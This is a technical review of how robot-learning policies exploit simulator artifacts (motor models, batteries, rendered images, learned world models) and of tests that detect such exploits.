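On the real leg, all six policies compared made many consecutive jumps on the first try. The six exclude policies with a fixed stiffness setting of 6 or more, which were unstable on hardware. The policy with adjustable stiffness went as high as 10 without trouble because it used high stiffness only when needed, such as at push-off, and a leg pressed against the ground tolerates more stiffness than one in the air. This policy also lost the least jumping height of the six. A sudden increase in stiffness around touchdown can therefore be a sound strategy, even though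 ideal timing makes it easier to learn.

### Minitaur and ANYmal

Two older studies made motor models a standard part of training for legged robots. Tan and colleagues started with Bullet's built-in motor, which computes a force that makes the joint's angle and speed satisfy the control law at the end of the time step. A real controller can use only the angle and speed measured at the start of the step, so high gains that are stable in Bullet can make a real motor oscillate.

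This artifact did not make the simulated robot faster. With the simulator's built-in motor model and no delay, training produced a slow walk, which Tan and colleagues thought might be due to too much damping. The real Minitaur fell immediately when it ran this policy. They then built a motor model that included the opposing voltage a spinning motor generates and the way torque levels off at high current, and they delayed the policy's sensor readings by the measured latency. Training then produced a gallop that reached 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

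A controlled comparison used three groups of 100 trotting controllers: one trained in the original simulation, one in the original simulation with random pushes, and one in the improved simulation with random pushes. The three best controllers from each group were each run three times on the robot. All nine had done well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulation did about as well on hardware. Controllers trained without the motor model failed on the robot, as did those trained without the delay.

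ANYmal, a four-legged robot, has springs inside its joints that make its motors harder to model. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the motor equations with a small neural network. The network predicted each joint's torque from the position errors and speeds now, 10 milliseconds ago and 20 milliseconds ago. Training required less than four minutes of recorded motion. On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-meters, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model.

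A running policy trained with this network reached 1.58 meters per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot. Policies trained with ideal motors shook violently and fell before completing a step. Policies trained with a hand-built motor model did the same, even though Hwangbo and colleagues had tuned the model for more than a week. They thought poorly modeled delays were the likely cause.

Both studies have strong hardware evidence that transfer depended on the motor model. Neither reports rerunning the failed policies in the corrected simulation, however, so it is unclear how much of each policy's simulated success depended on ideal motors. A policy that balances only because its corrections arrive instantly is exploiting the simulator, even if its gait looks normal. But a policy that could tolerate the delay alone could still fall because the ideal motor model's torque was off by several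 newton-meters.

### A flip beyond the motor's limits

In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues trained two policies to make a single-leg robot do a front flip. The robot weighs 12.45 kilograms and stands 89 centimeters tall with its knee straight. They trained one policy with fixed limits on torque and speed, and the other with a torque limit that fell as the motor sped up.

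The policy trained with fixed limits completed the flip in its own simulation. With the same policy under the realistic limit, the robot rotated too slowly and landed before completing the flip. The policy had relied on impossible combinations of torque and speed at takeoff, as the leg pushed off, and in the air, as the knee folded quickly to speed up the rotation.

The realistic limit made the flip harder, but the other policy still completed it in simulation and on the real robot. Kang and colleagues did not run the policy with the impossible torques on hardware, so there is good evidence that the artifact existed and was removed, but no physical test of the exploit.

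Simulated gears also never break. In early hardware tests, landing impacts destroyed a gear in the robot's drive. The researchers then penalized high gear loads and ended the training episode with 50% probability whenever a load passed a critical threshold. Without this early termination, a policy could briefly overload the gears to earn more reward later.

### Measuring the motors

Many recent projects measure their motors before training. *Booster Lab* (2026) reports torque and speed measurements for the Booster T1 humanoid. Its developers kept fixed limits but set them at the point where each motor's torque starts to fall as speed increases, which is 60 newton-meters and 12.57 radians per second for the knee. These limits prevent the policy from using more power than the real motor can produce, but they also rule out the higher speeds that the motor reaches at lower torque. For extreme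 humanoid motion, *OmniXtreme* (2026) describes a more exact alternative, which varies the torque limit with speed and then models friction losses inside the motor.

Learned motor models are now used beyond legged robots, for instance for an excavator's hydraulics. But *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) points out that the original method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack. Without a good model, developers often adjust the reward after each failure on hardware. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) criticizes this as an unstructured process that can take many rounds and makes the rewards less and less physically meaningful.

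### Shared batteries

Even if a simulator models each motor accurately, it can overestimate the power available to the robot, because all the motors share one battery. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. Before they modeled the battery, the upward jump drew so much current that the voltage fell too low to keep the robot running (a brownout).

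Their battery model adds up the torques of all the joints and lowers the voltage toward

V_nom − k_sag · Σ|τ|,

where V_nom is the battery's nominal voltage and k_sag sets how strongly it sags. A lower voltage reduces each motor's standstill torque and top speed by the same fraction. Since peak power depends on the product of the two, a 15% drop in voltage costs about 28% of it.

The researchers also penalized voltages below 40 volts. With both changes, the robot never browned out in hardware trials and completed the full sequence in 14 of 15 attempts. The motors' output peaked at 2.11 kilowatts in a measured run, and the voltage fell as low as 34.7 volts. The earlier brownouts are one of the clearest hardware failures linked to an idealized power supply. But the researchers changed the simulated battery and the reward together, so it's unclear which change prevented the brownouts.

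Other robots limit their own power use before the battery fails. Spot, a four-legged robot, adds up the power its motors would draw and reduces some of their torques if the total is too high. *ZEST* (2026) reports that the simulation had to include this mechanism for continuous backflips to transfer to the real robot. For a quadrotor, *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) goes further by giving the policy a voltage reading, so that it can adapt as the available thrust changes.

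### Random torques during training

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, made the simulated motors unreliable instead of accurate. They point out that changing a simulated mass or damping value has the same effect as adding torque at the joints. Domain randomization therefore amounts to adding random torques, but only in forms the engine's equations can produce.

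The researchers replaced most of this randomization with a neural network that had random weights. It took in the robot's state and added a torque of up to 50 newton-meters at each joint. They never trained this network, and they gave it new random weights in every episode so that a policy couldn't adapt to one particular error. They found that half of the simulated robots had to train without the added torques for the policy to learn a proper gait.

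The robot was TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimeters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. The researchers compared their method with ordinary domain randomization and with random force injection, an earlier method that adds random torques independent of the robot's state. In one simulated test, they attached a spring to every joint, though none of the policies had trained with springs. The table gives average walking speeds in meters per second, for a commanded speed of 0.8.

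| Training | Normal joints | Joints with springs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Random force injection | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Random neural network | 0.83 | 0.36 |

With the springs attached, the policies trained with the new method walked fastest and kept the largest share of their normal speed, but the domain randomization policies walked at only about half the commanded speed even without them. The springs also imitate real flexibility poorly, because they pull each joint back toward its starting position instead of bending between the motor and the leg.

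On a laboratory floor, the real robot walked about equally well with all three methods. On a gym mat 6 centimeters thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, those trained with random forces had mixed results, and all those trained with the random network made it across. This supports Cha and colleagues' claim of greater robustness, but a soft mat mostly tests contact rather than motors. All the policies had trained with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds, so none could have learned to rely on instant feedback.

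## Vision policies that rely on rendered images

Many robots steer by camera, so their simulators have to compute images as well as motion. The renderer, which draws the images, also has artifacts, and a policy can come to depend on them even if the physics is accurate.

### What simulated cameras leave out

Many renderers treat the camera as an ideal pinhole that captures the whole image at once. Aljalbout and colleagues list lens flare, color fringes and rolling-shutter distortion (skew that occurs when a moving sensor reads out an image row by row) among the effects this omits. Simple renderers also repeat a few textures, simplify shadows, and keep the exposure constant, while a real camera darkens the image when it turns toward a window. Some rendering errors have no real counterpart. For example, a renderer may sample only one point of the scene per pixel, which makes thin edges jagged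 or causes them to flicker, an effect known as aliasing. *TACT-ful* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk, blurs its depth images to suppress aliasing.

Depth cameras, which measure the distance at each pixel, differ even more from their simulated versions. A stereo depth camera looks for the same point in two pictures taken from slightly different positions. The point shifts between them by fb/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, b the separation of the two lenses and d the distance. An error of e pixels in this shift therefore causes a distance error of about

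e · d²/(fb).

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 400 pixels and lenses 5 centimeters apart, a matching error of half a pixel changes the measured distance by 2.5 centimeters at 1 meter and by 10 centimeters at 2 meters. The matching can also fail completely. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) mentions missing data around the edges of objects, on some surfaces, and very close to the camera. Glass, mirrors and dark materials often cause problems. A simulator takes the distance directly from its 3D model, so every pixel gets a value without these errors.

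A simulated camera also stays exactly where the developer put it. *VisualMimic* (2025) reports that the camera on a real Unitree G1 humanoid drifted slightly because the neck was not rigid. The policy was trained to allow for up to 5 degrees of camera error, which would shift the apparent position of a point 2 meters away by up to about 17 centimeters.

### How a regularity becomes a cue

If a renderer draws a dark shadow under the target object and nowhere else, a policy can find the target by its shape or by heading for the darkest patch of floor. Both methods earn the same reward in training, so the policy may learn whichever is easier. On a real floor every object has a shadow, so a policy that learned to look for the shadow could go to the wrong object.

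*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this as shortcut learning, in which a policy exploits a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule and fails when conditions change. More data helps only if it includes the relevant variation, so adding episodes with the same shadow would change nothing. Even if the shadow were in the wrong place in 2% of episodes, a policy that followed it would lose at most 2% of its successes.

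A policy can rely on a strong visual cue without exploiting an artifact. *The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding cones to rendered scenes to mark the route leads to better policies. Following cones is a sound strategy if the real course has cones too.

A policy can also fail on real images because they are unfamiliar, even if it has not relied on a false cue. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. On a real arm, the model succeeded in 77.5% of trials without mirrors, 52.5% with an upright mirror nearby, and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Nothing suggests that it had relied on a flaw in a renderer.

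### Legged robots and clean depth

Depth noise matters most when a robot has to judge an edge. To jump a gap, it needs to see both rims, where stereo cameras tend to lose data. In *DAWN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three policies for the four-legged Unitree Go1. The first trained on clean depth images. The second had the same design but trained on noisy images, in which each pixel on a sharp edge had up to a 60% chance of dropping out. The third, DAWN, also received noisy images and had to reconstruct the clean ones from them.

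In simulation with this noise, the clean-trained policy succeeded on about 74% of the hardest obstacles and DAWN on 88%. At the highest noise level, success fell to about 57% and 82%. The policies and the physics stayed the same, so the further loss came from the images.

On the real robot indoors, all three policies succeeded in at least 90% of trials at every difficulty. They differed outdoors, where sunlight interferes with the camera's infrared light. Across the hardest stairs, gap and step, the clean-trained policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, the noise-trained one in 16 and DAWN in 21. The results for each obstacle are weak evidence because each policy had only ten trials per obstacle. At the 70-centimeter gap, the clean-trained policy succeeded three times and DAWN six. The test also put the clean-trained policy at a disadvantage, because its original design filters real depth images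 and the researchers had turned off the camera's filters.

The clean-trained policy depended partly on clean edges, but it had learned to find the obstacle and cross it, which worked indoors on real images. This case is therefore closer to ordinary model error than to an exploit.

*Now You See That* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested humanoid policies by using CycleGAN, an image-translation method, to make simulated depth images look like real ones without changing the physics. A policy trained with only simple noise succeeded in 43.0% of these runs and used 71% more power than with clean images. A policy trained with a detailed model of the camera's errors succeeded in 98.9% and used 6% more power. The second policy then succeeded in 88 of 90 trials on a real robot. Both failures happened on the way down stairs, where the edge of each step partly hides the next foothold. The researchers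 report no hardware trials of the first policy, so the 43.0% is only a prediction of how it would perform on a real robot.

*VisualMimic* reports that its humanoid behaved unstably on real hardware unless the policy was trained on depth images with random parts covered by blank rectangles. The paper describes this only briefly and gives no counts.

### Empty backgrounds and random textures

A policy can also depend on what the simulated world lacks. *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares a depth policy with a range of 5 meters to one with a range of 2 meters. Both were trained in scenes that contained little besides the obstacles. In simulated replicas of real places, chairs, walls and railings interfered with the 5-meter policy. It reached 56% of its goals on hurdles in a laboratory scene and 54% in an urban one, compared with 84% and 85%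 for the 2-meter policy, but it did slightly better on a lawn, 78% to 71%.

This pattern suggests that the policy had learned to rely on an empty background. The comparison is imperfect because the short-range policy also had a narrower field of view, and only that policy was run on hardware. Limiting the view also wouldn't help in a task with distant targets.

Yu and colleagues then compared two policies that used color images. One trained with random textures on every surface, and the other on images that a generative model made from the simulated scene, keeping its geometry. Both learned by imitating an expert controller that had perfect terrain data. The table gives their success rates, in percent, on a real Go1.

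| Task | Trials | Random textures | Generated images | Short-range depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a cone | 20 | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| Follow a soccer ball | 20 | 35 | 85 | 65 |
| Dark hurdle | 15 | 27 | 87 | 87 |
| Light hurdles | 15 | 40 | 73 | 80 |
| Stairs | 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The random-texture policy recognized the cone's orange color well but struggled with the pattern on the ball, and it often ran straight into hurdles. It may have relied too much on color, but this isn't a renderer artifact because the real cone is also orange. The results show that training on random textures alone gave the policy too little exposure to realistic scenes.

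Problems with rendered color images are much older. *Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (2017) describes early experiments in which slight shifts, noise or color changes in simulated images sharply reduced a policy's performance. Performance fell even further when the images came from a real camera pointed at the screen displaying the simulation. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) later tested simulation-trained policies on seven tasks with a real arm. Policies never succeeded when training altered only the finished images and not the scene. Adding random textures to the scene raised the average to 11.3 successes in 20 attempts. Either reliance on the original textures or simple unfamiliarity with real ones could explain this result.

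### Hidden signals in translated images

Another remedy is to make simulated images look real. CycleGAN learns to do this from unpaired simulated and real images. One network, G, translates a simulated image x into a realistic one, and another, F, translates real images into simulated ones. Two more networks learn to distinguish translated images from genuine ones, and G and F learn to produce images that these networks misclassify. G could still produce a realistic image unrelated to x, so training also penalizes the difference between x and F(G(x)), the image after translation in both directions.

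A network can reconstruct an image from its translation even if the translation has lost visible details of the original. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to translate between aerial photographs and maps. In one example, a white roof with black dots became a plain gray area on the map, but the dots reappeared when the second network turned the map back into a photograph. The first network had hidden the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the hidden pattern.

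Translating simulated images into realistic ones could create a new artifact in robot training. Suppose the translation network, G, erases a cup from the visible picture but stores its position in a faint pattern. The reverse network, F, can use the pattern to restore the cup, so the round trip looks perfect. A policy trained on G's images could learn to read the pattern and grasp well in simulation, but images from a real camera would never contain that pattern.

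Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *RL-CycleGAN*, did see CycleGAN delete and add objects in images for a grasping robot. Their response was to tie the translation to the task. A Q-network estimates the future reward of taking an action, given an image. The images x, G(x) and F(G(x)) should all show the same scene, so the same action should have the same value in each. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three estimates, training adds the penalty

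(q₁ − q₂)² + (q₁ − q₃)² + (q₂ − q₃)²,

and the equivalent penalty for translations that start from a real image. If G deletes the cup, the estimated value of reaching for it should fall, which raises the penalty.

A policy trained on plain simulated images grasped successfully 95% of the time in simulation but only 21% of the time on real arms. Randomizing colors and textures raised real-world success to 37%. Using CycleGAN to make the simulated images look real raised it to 61%, and RL-CycleGAN raised it to 70%. All of these policies trained only in simulation, but the two GANs learned from images of 580,000 real grasps. Changing the images recovered about two thirds of the lost performance, which suggests that most of the original failure was visual. These results don't show whether the first policy had exploited a particular cue.

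RL-CycleGAN also can't rule out hidden signals, because the Q-networks receive the translated images and could learn to detect the signals. Training the Q-networks on real images as well discourages this. But Rao and colleagues got their best results by freezing the translator and training a new grasping network from scratch, and that network could also learn to detect the signals.

Chu and colleagues' results suggest an easy check, which is to add faint noise to the translated images and rerun the policy in simulation. Performance should drop only slightly if the policy relies on visible objects, but much more if it uses the hidden signal. Another check would be to filter out fine detail. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) did this with translated microscope images and got better results from a network that outlines cell nuclei. Rao and colleagues describe neither check. The concern also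 applies to Sun and colleagues' humanoid test, since traces of the clean depth image could survive translation and make the test too easy.

### Replicas of real places

Gaussian splatting, another way to get realistic images, turns photographs of a place into a cloud of small, soft-edged colored blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. Chen and colleagues used it to build more than 60 replicas of indoor and outdoor places, with a separate 3D mesh to handle collisions. They tested a policy from Yu and colleagues' project in real scenes and in replicas of them. It completed 75% of the hurdle course in both, but 60% of the stairs in reality and 85% in the replica. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap on the stairs to physical details that the replica lacked despite its realistic images.

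Tests in simulated replicas can also miss a policy's visual weakness. On Yu and colleagues' three replica staircases, the random-texture policy reached 83% of its goals on average, and the policy trained on generated images reached 84%. On real stairs, the random-texture policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the other policy in all 10. The researchers thought the random-texture policy could climb the replica stairs by repeating the same gait once it had recognized the first step. The comparison is rough because the real and simulated tests used different staircases.

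Splatting also produces artifacts. The blobs can fit the original photographs too closely and look wrong from other viewpoints, such as a low robot's view of a scene photographed by a standing person. Chen and colleagues recommend their replicas mainly for testing and warn against training only on images rendered this way.

Researchers also use replicas to test policies that learned from real images. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found that placing a real photograph behind the simulated objects was often not enough, because policies were also sensitive to the textures of the objects and the robot arm. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a strong correlation between results in its replica and results in the real world. A policy that never trained on rendered images can't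 have learned to exploit them, so errors in the replica may be the cause of a low score there.

### Testing the pictures separately

The broadest test is to change the renderer and keep the physics fixed, as Sun and colleagues did. A large drop in performance shows that the policy depends on something in the images, but doesn't show what. It also doesn't show whether the new renderer removed a cue the policy used or just produced images that looked unfamiliar. A policy that passes may still rely on a feature common to both renderers, such as a perfectly placed camera.

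Masking a visual cue can help test whether a policy relies on it. For example, a researcher could erase the shadow under the target and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Because the erasure also makes the image unfamiliar to the policy, the researcher should compare the result with that of erasing a similar patch elsewhere.

Moving a suspected cue, such as a shadow, is more informative than removing it. If the target is on the left and its shadow is on the right, a policy that uses shape will go left and one that follows the shadow will go right. A policy that is simply disrupted by the unusual image should show no consistent preference for the shadow, so consistently going right would be strong evidence of a shortcut. The test can run in simulation, without risking a robot, but it only works for cues that someone already suspects.

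*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) tests policies on a real arm by adding conspicuous but irrelevant objects or markings to the scene. Its training method, which directs a policy's attention to relevant objects, improved success on all five tasks, with and without the distractions. This kind of test measures resistance to distraction, but it can't show that a policy had relied on a particular cue in simulation.

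Researchers can record images on the real robot and feed them to the policy without letting it control the robot. Comparing its commands with those it gives for rendered images of the same scene can reveal, for example, that it doesn't respond to a real hurdle. Choi and colleagues similarly checked that DAWN could reconstruct clean terrain from real depth images. But recorded images don't change in response to the policy's commands, so this test can't predict a success rate. A steering error that looks harmless in each image could still carry the robot off course after ten steps.

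## Policies trained inside learned simulators

A neural network trained on recordings can respond to a policy's commands, so it can replace the physics engine. Roboticists call such a network a learned simulator or a world model. It is most useful where engineers can't write a physics simulation that is accurate or fast enough.

### Running on its own predictions

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, built a learned simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D. It reads the last 32 states and commands, which cover 0.64 seconds, and predicts the state 0.02 seconds later:

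s′ₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ₋₃₁, …, sₜ, aₜ₋₃₁, …, aₜ),

where s is the robot's state, a the command and s′ the prediction. The prediction then joins the history as if it were a measurement, and the network predicts again. Policy training repeats this for 100 steps, or two seconds of motion.

Each error therefore becomes part of the next input. A network trained only to predict one step from true states is never trained on inputs that contain its own errors, so Li and colleagues trained theirs on eight of its own predictions in a row. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, which the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh completed in November 2026, compared the two methods. Networks trained on one step had 14% less error at the first step than those trained on eight, but 2.6 times as much after 100 steps. Over two seconds, a small error more than tripled in the one-step networks and shrank by more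 than half in the eight-step networks.

Drift of this kind is ordinary model error. Exploits arise because the policy also decides which states the network has to predict. If the recordings contain only upright walking, they don't determine what the network predicts for a robot tilted at 40 degrees. If the network predicts fast forward motion, training will favor tilting. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation.

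Researchers cannot switch off an artifact in a learned simulator, because no separate setting controls it. The closest substitute for an artifact removal test is to run the policy in the system that the network imitates. The comparison is fairly clean if that system is a game or a physics engine.

### Monsters that never fire

The best-known case is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small policy entirely inside the simulation this network produced.

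In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it vanish, although the real game has no such rule. The policy also received the simulator network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal states.

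To fix this, they made the predictions more random. The network outputs probabilities for what happens next and draws from them, and a "temperature" setting controls how random the draw is. They trained policies at five temperatures and ran each 100 times in the real game. The table gives the average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
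| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better than chance. But these results don't measure the fireball trick alone. At a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired, so the policy didn't need a trick and couldn't learn to dodge. Finding the best temperature also required scores from the real game. This case involved no robot, but the equivalent for one would be hardware trials.

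### Penalizing disagreement

The standard defense is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. Where data are plentiful, the networks should agree. Elsewhere they tend to differ, because nothing in the data forces them to the same answer. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a reward that subtracts a measure of the model's uncertainty. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, adapted it for robots as

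r̃ = r − λu, with u = Var(μ₁, …, μ₅),

where r is the ordinary reward, μ₁ to μ₅ are the five predictions of the next state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On ANYmal D, policies trained with λ at 0.5 or below earned high rewards in the learned simulator but collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. Policies trained with λ at 2.0 or above mostly stood still, while a value of 1.0 produced walking. The low-λ results are good evidence that those policies exploited the simulator, though the paper doesn't present these tests as hardware trials.

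The penalty fails when the networks agree and are all wrong. If y is the true next state and μ̄ the average prediction, the mean squared error of the five networks splits exactly into two parts:

⅕ Σ(μᵢ − y)² = Var(μ₁, …, μ₅) + (μ̄ − y)².

The penalty includes only the first part, the variance. If the five networks predict forward speeds of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 meters per second when the robot would have fallen and stopped, the variance is 0.0002, but the squared error of the average is 1. Networks trained on the same recordings can easily share such an error, for instance if none of the recordings includes a fall.

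*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared such penalties with the true error on data collected by other policies. Singh made a similar comparison using the ANYmal D model that Li and colleagues released. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. The model may have been trained on the recordings used for this test, so its results on new data could be worse.

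No single λ can correct for the spread being too small, because the shortfall changes with the number of steps predicted. To cover 68% of outcomes, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger after one step and 31 times larger after 100. One cause is that the five predictors share 89% of their parameters and a common memory, and at each step all five continue from their average prediction. When each continued from its own prediction instead, coverage rose to 33%.

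The penalty can also be too strong. Singh trained a new simulator on 6 million transitions from a physics engine, and its predictors disagreed more than those of the released model. With the same λ, the policy learned to end each simulated episode immediately, because the penalties outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes this partly to mistakes in his training setup.

### Results on ANYmal D and Unitree G1

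Both Robotic World Model papers report policies that worked on real robots. In the first, Li and colleagues trained the network on 6 million transitions from a physics simulator, then trained policies inside the network and ran them on ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid without further adjustment. The robots followed velocity commands and stayed up when disturbed. The paper lists a "real tracking reward" of 0.90, the same as for a policy trained directly in a physics simulator, but doesn't describe the trials behind it. Because the training data were simulated, the network could also have learned the physics simulator's artifacts.

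Early in training, the policy exploited small optimistic errors in the network's predictions, so the predicted rewards rose above the true ones. New data from the environment then corrected the network, and the predicted and true rewards converged. Collecting this data involved more than 20 failures per training run on average, mainly collisions. These happened in simulation, and Li and colleagues cite the danger to the robot as one reason they did not train on hardware.

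For the second paper, Li and colleagues collected about an hour of data from a real ANYmal D. They report that a policy trained on recorded data alone ran on the robot, with a video as evidence. In the appendix, however, they say that real data and the penalty weren't enough for fully stable training, partly because the robot's data had no contact labels, and that adding simulated data helped. Neither paper reports hardware trials of a policy that had exploited the network, so the physical evidence covers only policies that worked.

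### Better predictions and worse policies

Singh tested whether a more accurate learned simulator gives better policies. He had no robot, so he tested the policies on a model of ANYmal D that he built in MuJoCo. Li and colleagues' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, which suggests it is a reasonable stand-in for the robot.

He first trained three simulators from scratch on the 200 seconds of simulated walking that Li and colleagues had released. Policies trained inside them fell in every MuJoCo episode, even though they had earned rewards of 3.8 to 5.1 in the learned simulators, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released model. The recordings contained no falls, and the new simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. The failed policies also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than Li and colleagues' policy.

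This was very probably exploitation, and Singh calls it model exploitation too. The policies scored well only because the simulators almost never predicted a fall, and the advantage vanished in MuJoCo. However, these simulators had no disagreement penalty. When Singh added the penalty, one policy stood still and another continued to fall every time.

The audit's most surprising result was that improving the released model's short-range predictions often led to failing policies. Singh briefly trained copies of the model on MuJoCo data and tested 18 of them, with two or three policies each. At one and eight steps ahead, all 18 predicted MuJoCo walking better than the original model did, but only two did so at 100 steps. In 13 of the copies, most policies failed, scoring below 0.15 on a walking scale where standing still earns 0.07 and Li and colleagues' policy earns 0.94. At the original learning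 rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause failure.

It is unclear whether these 13 failures were exploitation, and Singh writes that he does not know why they happened. Of the 27 policies that failed, 21 fell in more than half of their episodes, as exploiting policies might. But in most copies the five predictors also disagreed more than before while the robot walked, so the penalty may have lowered the reward for walking so much that the policies did not learn to walk, which would be nearly the opposite of an exploit. Comparing each policy's reward inside its simulator with its result in MuJoCo would help distinguish these explanations, because an exploiting policy should score well inside its simulator, but Singh does not report the simulator rewards.

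Singh ran Li and colleagues' policy inside each of the 19 simulators (the original and its copies) and measured how well it followed commands and how much the predictors disagreed. Both measures had correlations of about 0.8 with the quality of the simulators' policies, while eight-step prediction error ranked the simulators partly in reverse. All the copies descend from one model, though, so these measures may only reflect how far each has moved from it. They also require a policy that already works.

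Singh did the audit alone with AI assistance, and no other group has reproduced it. It covers one gait on flat ground, and its main planned comparisons between checks were inconclusive. Singh trained the policies on an old laptop and stopped after 500 updates, so even policies from the unmodified model fell in 31% to 37% of episodes. Longer training might change which copies fail.

### Simulators that predict video

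Robots that handle objects often act on camera images, so some learned simulators generate video. The simulator predicts the next images from the robot's commands, the policy responds to those images, and a vision-language model often judges whether the task succeeded. In the typical artifact, the gripper misses an object but the generated video shows a successful lift. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this an interaction hallucination. A policy could exploit it to earn full reward by closing its gripper beside the object.

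Several projects try to prevent this. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds video models especially unreliable on near misses, so it adds them to the training data and retrains the video model on attempts by each updated policy. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to generated episodes that another network scores as unreliable. It reports better policies, but only on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

Training in generated video can improve a policy's performance on real robots. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that on the Bridge robot setup its policies did up to 18 times as well as policies trained by imitation alone, and up to twice as well as policies trained in a conventional simulator. If the measure is success rate, the imitation-trained policy in the 18-fold comparison succeeded at most 5.6% of the time. *WoVR* (2026), which limits how far training relies on the video model, also reports gains on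 several real robots. These results show that training can succeed despite the video model's errors, but they don't show how often policies exploited those errors.

Researchers also use video models to score finished policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that scores from generated video ranked policies in the right order, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to generate. Later papers report these correlations between predicted and real success rates: 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), 0.95 in *ProWorld*, and 0.98 for six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026).

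A high correlation can still hide inflated scores. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares generated videos with the results of a conventional simulator. For the earlier video models it tested, the fitted line was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087.

A policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. The inflation is therefore greatest for bad policies, which have the most failed grasps that the model can wrongly predict as successes. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

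These correlations are weak evidence about exploitation. The six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* came from a public leaderboard, so they had not trained against the video model that scored them. That model also replayed fixed sequences of commands, so the policies couldn't react to its mistakes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits an artifact. A direct test would measure policies' success at several stages of training, both in the video model and on a robot. If the policies were exploiting the model, predicted success would keep rising after real success had leveled off.

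## Why testing in the training simulator misses exploits

Researchers often test a finished policy in the simulator they trained it in, using new random seeds, starting positions or scenes. These tests are easy to run and can cover thousands of episodes. They catch many faults, but a policy that reliably exploits the simulator will pass them.

### Splitting the score

A policy's score in one simulated test is the sum of three parts:

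S = R + A + e.

R is the policy's average score on the physical robot. A, the artifact bonus, is the amount that the simulator's errors add to the policy's average score, and it is negative if the errors make the task harder. It includes ordinary model error as well as exploits. The last term, e, is luck, such as an easy starting position.

Training raises S without measuring R and A separately, so equal gains in either are rewarded equally. Once a policy does the task about as well as the real robot can, any lasting rise in S must come from A.

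A second test in the same simulator changes the luck but not R or A, because the policy and the simulator are the same. Running more episodes averages out the luck. If a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated episodes, the standard error is 3 percentage points after 100 episodes and 0.3 points after 10,000. The researcher then has a very precise estimate of R + A but still can't tell how much of it is R and how much is A.

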